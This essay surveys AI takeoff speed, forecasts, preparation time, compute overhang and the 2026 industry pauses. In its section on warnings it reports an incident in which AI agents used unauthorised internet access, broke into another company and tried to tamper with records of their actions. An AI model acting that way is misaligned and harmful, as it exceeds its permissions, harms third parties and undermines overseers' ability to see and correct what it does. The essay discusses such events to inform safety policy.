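*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of American adults with those of Anthropic's staff. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem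 to agree about how AI's abilities affect jobs, but to disagree about what those abilities will be and how much time they save.

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In the institute's spring survey, experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, a model had already passed three hours.

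Correcting this error would make the rapid scenario more likely, but it would barely change the economists' growth forecasts. An economist who became certain of the rapid scenario, and otherwise agreed with the median, would raise their forecast for 2025 to 2029 from 2.5% to 3.3%. They would expect explosive growth only if they also changed their mind about how quickly firms can adopt such AI and how much the tasks it still can't do would limit growth.

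## What the length of a takeoff means for preparation

The length of a takeoff determines which preparations people could still begin once it was under way, because a major law can take years to pass, while an outside audit of an AI company can take weeks. The European Union's AI Act took about three years and three months, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 until the law came into force in August 2024. The table shows how many laws like it, or other projects and events, would fit one after another into takeoffs of four lengths.

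| | Ten years | Three years | One year | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws like the AI Act | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Books, from first plan to real influence | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| American presidential elections | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Safety research projects | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Major model releases | 40 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Outside audits | 47 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The audits take eleven weeks each, as long as METR's staff spent at Anthropic. Each model takes three months to train, the low end of the range Chan and colleagues report. A year for a safety project is a round number for illustration. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, according to Ord's estimate in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

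During a ten-year takeoff, a parliament could pass a law, learn where it failed and pass a better one. Universities could train new safety researchers, and American voters would have at least two chances to change their government's approach. During a three-year takeoff, researchers could run a few projects that built on one another, but a law like the AI Act would come too late unless work on it had already begun.

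In a one-year takeoff, officials and executives already in office would make most of the decisions. By the time a safety project begun on the first day ended, developers would have released four new models, so its results might apply only to old ones. In a three-month takeoff, people could do little more than carry out existing plans, and a single audit begun on the first day would finish about two weeks before the takeoff ended.

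The AI Act is a slow example because 27 governments and the European Parliament had to agree on it. Legislatures can pass emergency laws much faster. Automated research could also shorten training, so a short takeoff could contain more new models than the table suggests.

Lawmakers can also use the time before a takeoff to prepare. If they started work in December 2026, a law that took as long as the AI Act would come into force around March 2030, in the last year of a three-year takeoff that began in January 2028. If they waited for the takeoff to begin, it would come into force about three months after the takeoff ended. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

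### Warning and time to act

Whether a takeoff is smooth affects how much warning people get, while its length affects how much they can do about it.

OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026 that is an example of a warning. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 isolated AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Altman later suggested that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

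These agents were far from superintelligent, and people found out what they had done. In a smooth takeoff, more incidents like this would probably happen before any AI could do irreversible damage. In an abrupt takeoff, the first AI to try something similar might succeed.

Weaker systems are also useful for controlling stronger ones. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that developers will probably rely on each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This is more likely to work if the new model is only slightly more capable than the old one, so a continuous takeoff helps even when it is fast.

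But a warning is useful only if there is time to respond, and some responses are much slower than the threats they address. Chan and colleagues give the example of engineered viruses. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. A one-year takeoff, even a smooth one, might therefore be long enough to repair software but too short to build vaccine factories.

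### A century of progress in ten years

Even ten years could feel short if technology advanced much faster than usual. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

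People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century but being awake only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their forecast begins with the growth of AI's cognitive labour. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many AI workers each year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times 4%, so they claim that AI labour is growing more than 500 times faster.

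This ratio makes the gap look larger than doubling times do. At that pace, AI labour doubles about every two and a half months, while human research effort doubles every 18 years, which is still a difference of about 80 times. If AI and human researchers contributed equally at the start of a year, total research effort would be 13 times as large by the end of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use Jones's equation for the growth of ideas to convert research effort into technological progress, with *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4. With 4% more researchers each year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Progress at ten times that pace would require a 21.5-fold jump in research effort, followed by growth of 40% a year as problems get harder. Over ten years, effort would have to rise about 620-fold. If it grew steadily instead of jumping at the start, it would have to double roughly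 every year.

Their conservative scenario far exceeds this. In it, training runs stop growing and AI does not set off a software feedback loop, but research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold over the decade. The equation then gives more than 300 years of ordinary progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, starting soon after AI matches human researchers.

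The most serious objection is that research also depends on experiments, equipment and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times as much extra effort, and their scenario still easily provides it. Trammell suggested to them a stricter assumption, that researchers increasingly have to wait for one another's results. Under that assumption, each doubling of effort adds about 0.8 percentage points to the pace of progress, which starts at 1.5% a year.

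Under this assumption, a ten-millionfold increase in effort raises the rate to 19.6% by the end of the decade, or 13 times the starting pace. If effort rises fivefold each year, the average pace over the decade is only about seven times normal, which gives 70 years of progress in ten. That figure also leaves out the growing difficulty of new discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this version of the equation makes their case much less clear.

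They reply that simulations could replace some experiments, that AI could design the remaining ones far better, and that overall progress could be fast even if some fields stood still. But the last reply weakens the comparison with the twentieth century. A decade with a hundred years of progress in mathematics and software but little in medicine or energy would raise fewer of the problems they want people to prepare for.

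### Which problems can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think the only preparation that matters is alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. In their view, other preparation would be useless if alignment fails, because AI would take over, and unnecessary if it succeeds, because people could ask the superintelligence to solve their other problems.

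MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems, but not for those that arise before superintelligence can help or those whose best solutions are available only before then.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Yes | Later AI would soon overtake the early work |
| Governing nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late in the takeoff |
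| Stopping a small group from using AI to seize power | No | The group might already control the superintelligence |
| Rules for using resources in space | No | Countries may reach major agreements by about 2027, and the last big treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
| Putting responsible people in charge | No | Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years |
| A deal between the United States and China to share power | No | A country that had already won the race would have little reason to share |

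The deal between the two countries depends on neither knowing which will win. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so both could gain by agreeing in advance. But the winner might break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a commitment credible would be very hard.

A smooth takeoff may also have no obvious start. If each new model is only a little better than the last, governments may never agree that something exceptional has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. They also want governments to let civil servants in sensitive jobs use the best AI models now, so that procurement rules and inexperience don't delay them later.

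They also propose starting the intelligence explosion earlier so that it lasts longer. Faster progress in AI software now would leave fewer improvements for automated researchers to find later, and the limited supply of chips would slow the researchers down sooner.

### Whether an early takeoff would be slower

Altman has made a similar argument for developing AI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff. The post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him and tries to make the best case for this view, though neither author fully accepts it.

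Much of their case rests on spare computing power, or "compute overhang". Suppose governments banned large training runs for three years but let companies keep making AI chips. If the stock of chips continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, it would be 36 times as large when the ban ended. Developers could then make a much bigger leap in one step than they could have three years earlier. They could also run 36 times as many copies of the first human-level AI, which would speed up later progress.

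The post also argues that a month during a takeoff is more useful for preparation than a month before it. During the takeoff, safety researchers will be able to experiment on powerful systems that don't exist yet, and governments usually regulate dangers after they have seen them. The post adds that developers can coordinate more easily while there are only a few leading companies, all of them Western and most openly concerned about safety.

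A reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since a takeoff's speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over when it starts. If they hurry and the takeoff turns out to be fast, they will have given up preparation time for nothing.

A comment under the post estimates the odds of this gamble by imagining two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, so hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, spare computing power is important and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Humanity's chance of survival averages 25% if companies hurry and 3% if they don't. But this result depends on assuming that the first world is almost hopeless. If going slowly gave humanity a 50% chance there, the average without hurrying would be 27.5%, slightly better than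 the 25% with hurrying.

Another reader guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten the takeoff by about three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause but software would not. A pause would then be worthwhile unless a month during takeoff was more than twice as valuable as a month now. Someone else in the discussion thought it was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would mean the pause was not worthwhile, but nobody has measured either number.

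In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), researchers at Forethought doubt that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. They argue that if AI is difficult to improve, it will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. An early takeoff would also probably come from software alone, while a later one would depend more on chip design and chip factories, which take longer to improve.

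This answers only part of the safest-path argument. If AI turns out to be hard to build, the timeline will be long and the takeoff slow, but deliberately delaying AI doesn't make it harder to build and could still leave developers with a stock of unused chips. The argument about spare computing power is a good reason to be wary of a pause that restricts training but not chip production. It is a weaker reason to build AI faster, because governments could limit chips as well. One reader thought limiting chips might be easier than limiting software, because chip production depends on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries.

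### Whether to concentrate on the shortest timelines

Many people who work on AI risk focus their efforts on very short timelines because the danger of an AI takeover seems greatest there and few others are ready. Forethought's researchers reply that preventing a takeover does more good if the world would otherwise go well. The benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover, and that value may depend on when AI arrives.

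Two of the researchers estimated this value for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. The table scales each researcher's estimates so that their figure for 2027 is 1.

| Full automation by the end of | One researcher's estimate | The other's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 |
| 2035 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2045 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Both thought that a takeoff around 2027 carried a greater risk of a few people seizing control, partly because it would be faster. Their main concern about a 2045 takeoff was that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence by then.

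Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by more there. The reduction would have to exceed about 1.3 to 1.5 points if the two cases were equally likely, or about 2.6 to 3 points if the 2035 case were twice as likely.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test, so they should focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People who want to improve the world that follows a successful takeoff should tentatively plan for even longer timelines. Forethought's researchers say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the numbers are best read as an illustration of the method.

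In an essay for Forethought, Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. By that estimate, a book that took five years would have about a four in five chance of appearing before transformative AI. The forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in November put its arrival much earlier, and if they are right, a book begun now would probably come too late. Ord thinks governments should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least prepared. But he warns that specialists in AI risk may already be giving it too much weight.

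### Proposals for governments

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Chan's coauthors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Developers use their best systems internally before releasing them, so a company could automate most of its research before outsiders noticed. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how staff supervise the AI and what has gone wrong. They also suggest placing independent auditors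 inside some companies, much as the US places nuclear inspectors at power stations.

Governments would also need ways to slow the process or change its direction. For example, they could require adequate safety measures before a company expanded its automated research, or limit how much AI's capabilities could increase in a given period. Data centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs, and developers could test the most dangerous systems on computers without internet access. International agreements would require a way to verify compliance, and Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification methods now.

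A government could misuse such powers to slow every company except one it favoured. Slowing AI would also postpone its benefits, such as new medical treatments. Chan and colleagues therefore do not recommend a particular speed limit.

Their other proposals, which would help society adapt, include emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, better defences against engineered diseases, and access to capable AI for citizens who want to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. These measures would be useful at any takeoff speed, but several involve new laws, institutions or physical equipment. In a takeoff of a year or less, governments would have to rely on what they already had in place.

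### How much time the pauses of 2026 bought

AI companies began to slow parts of their own work in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Even if all of its research had stopped, the pause would have set the company back only about eleven days, and its competitors could have continued.

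Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a particular incident. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the actual delay is slightly longer.

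The two figures measure different things. Six weeks is how much later the training run starts. In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and working with the models they already have, so the later run should produce a better model. They mainly lose the new model's help during those six weeks. If that help would have made progress 6% faster, for example, the delay would set them back about two and a half days.

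Even a six-week pause in pretraining could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One company can therefore lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI.

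*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes industry-wide rules, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for research that makes later models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Such waits could have a larger effect than the training delay because they would apply to one model after another. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones.

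| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | No separate figure | No separate figure | 126 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | No separate figure |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these estimates come from the model that had badly underestimated AI's effect on research by October 2026, so the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the exact number of days.

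By these estimates, a 60-day wait would lengthen a one-year takeoff to about 16 months. The extra four months would be enough time for two more outside audits, but not for a law like the AI Act. They are also well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

Critics want a much greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He thinks a 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland thinks development needs to be slower for many years. That is longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree on it. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world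 would lose the technology's benefits.

Anthropic believes a coordinated slowdown could hold only if the leading companies joined and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. He wanted them to use the extra time to build some.

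A short delay is more valuable if more people work on safety during it. A reader of StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Doubling the number of safety researchers for a year could, at best, add as much work as an extra year with the original team. But it wouldn't give legislators or voters any more time, and some experiments would take just as long with more people.
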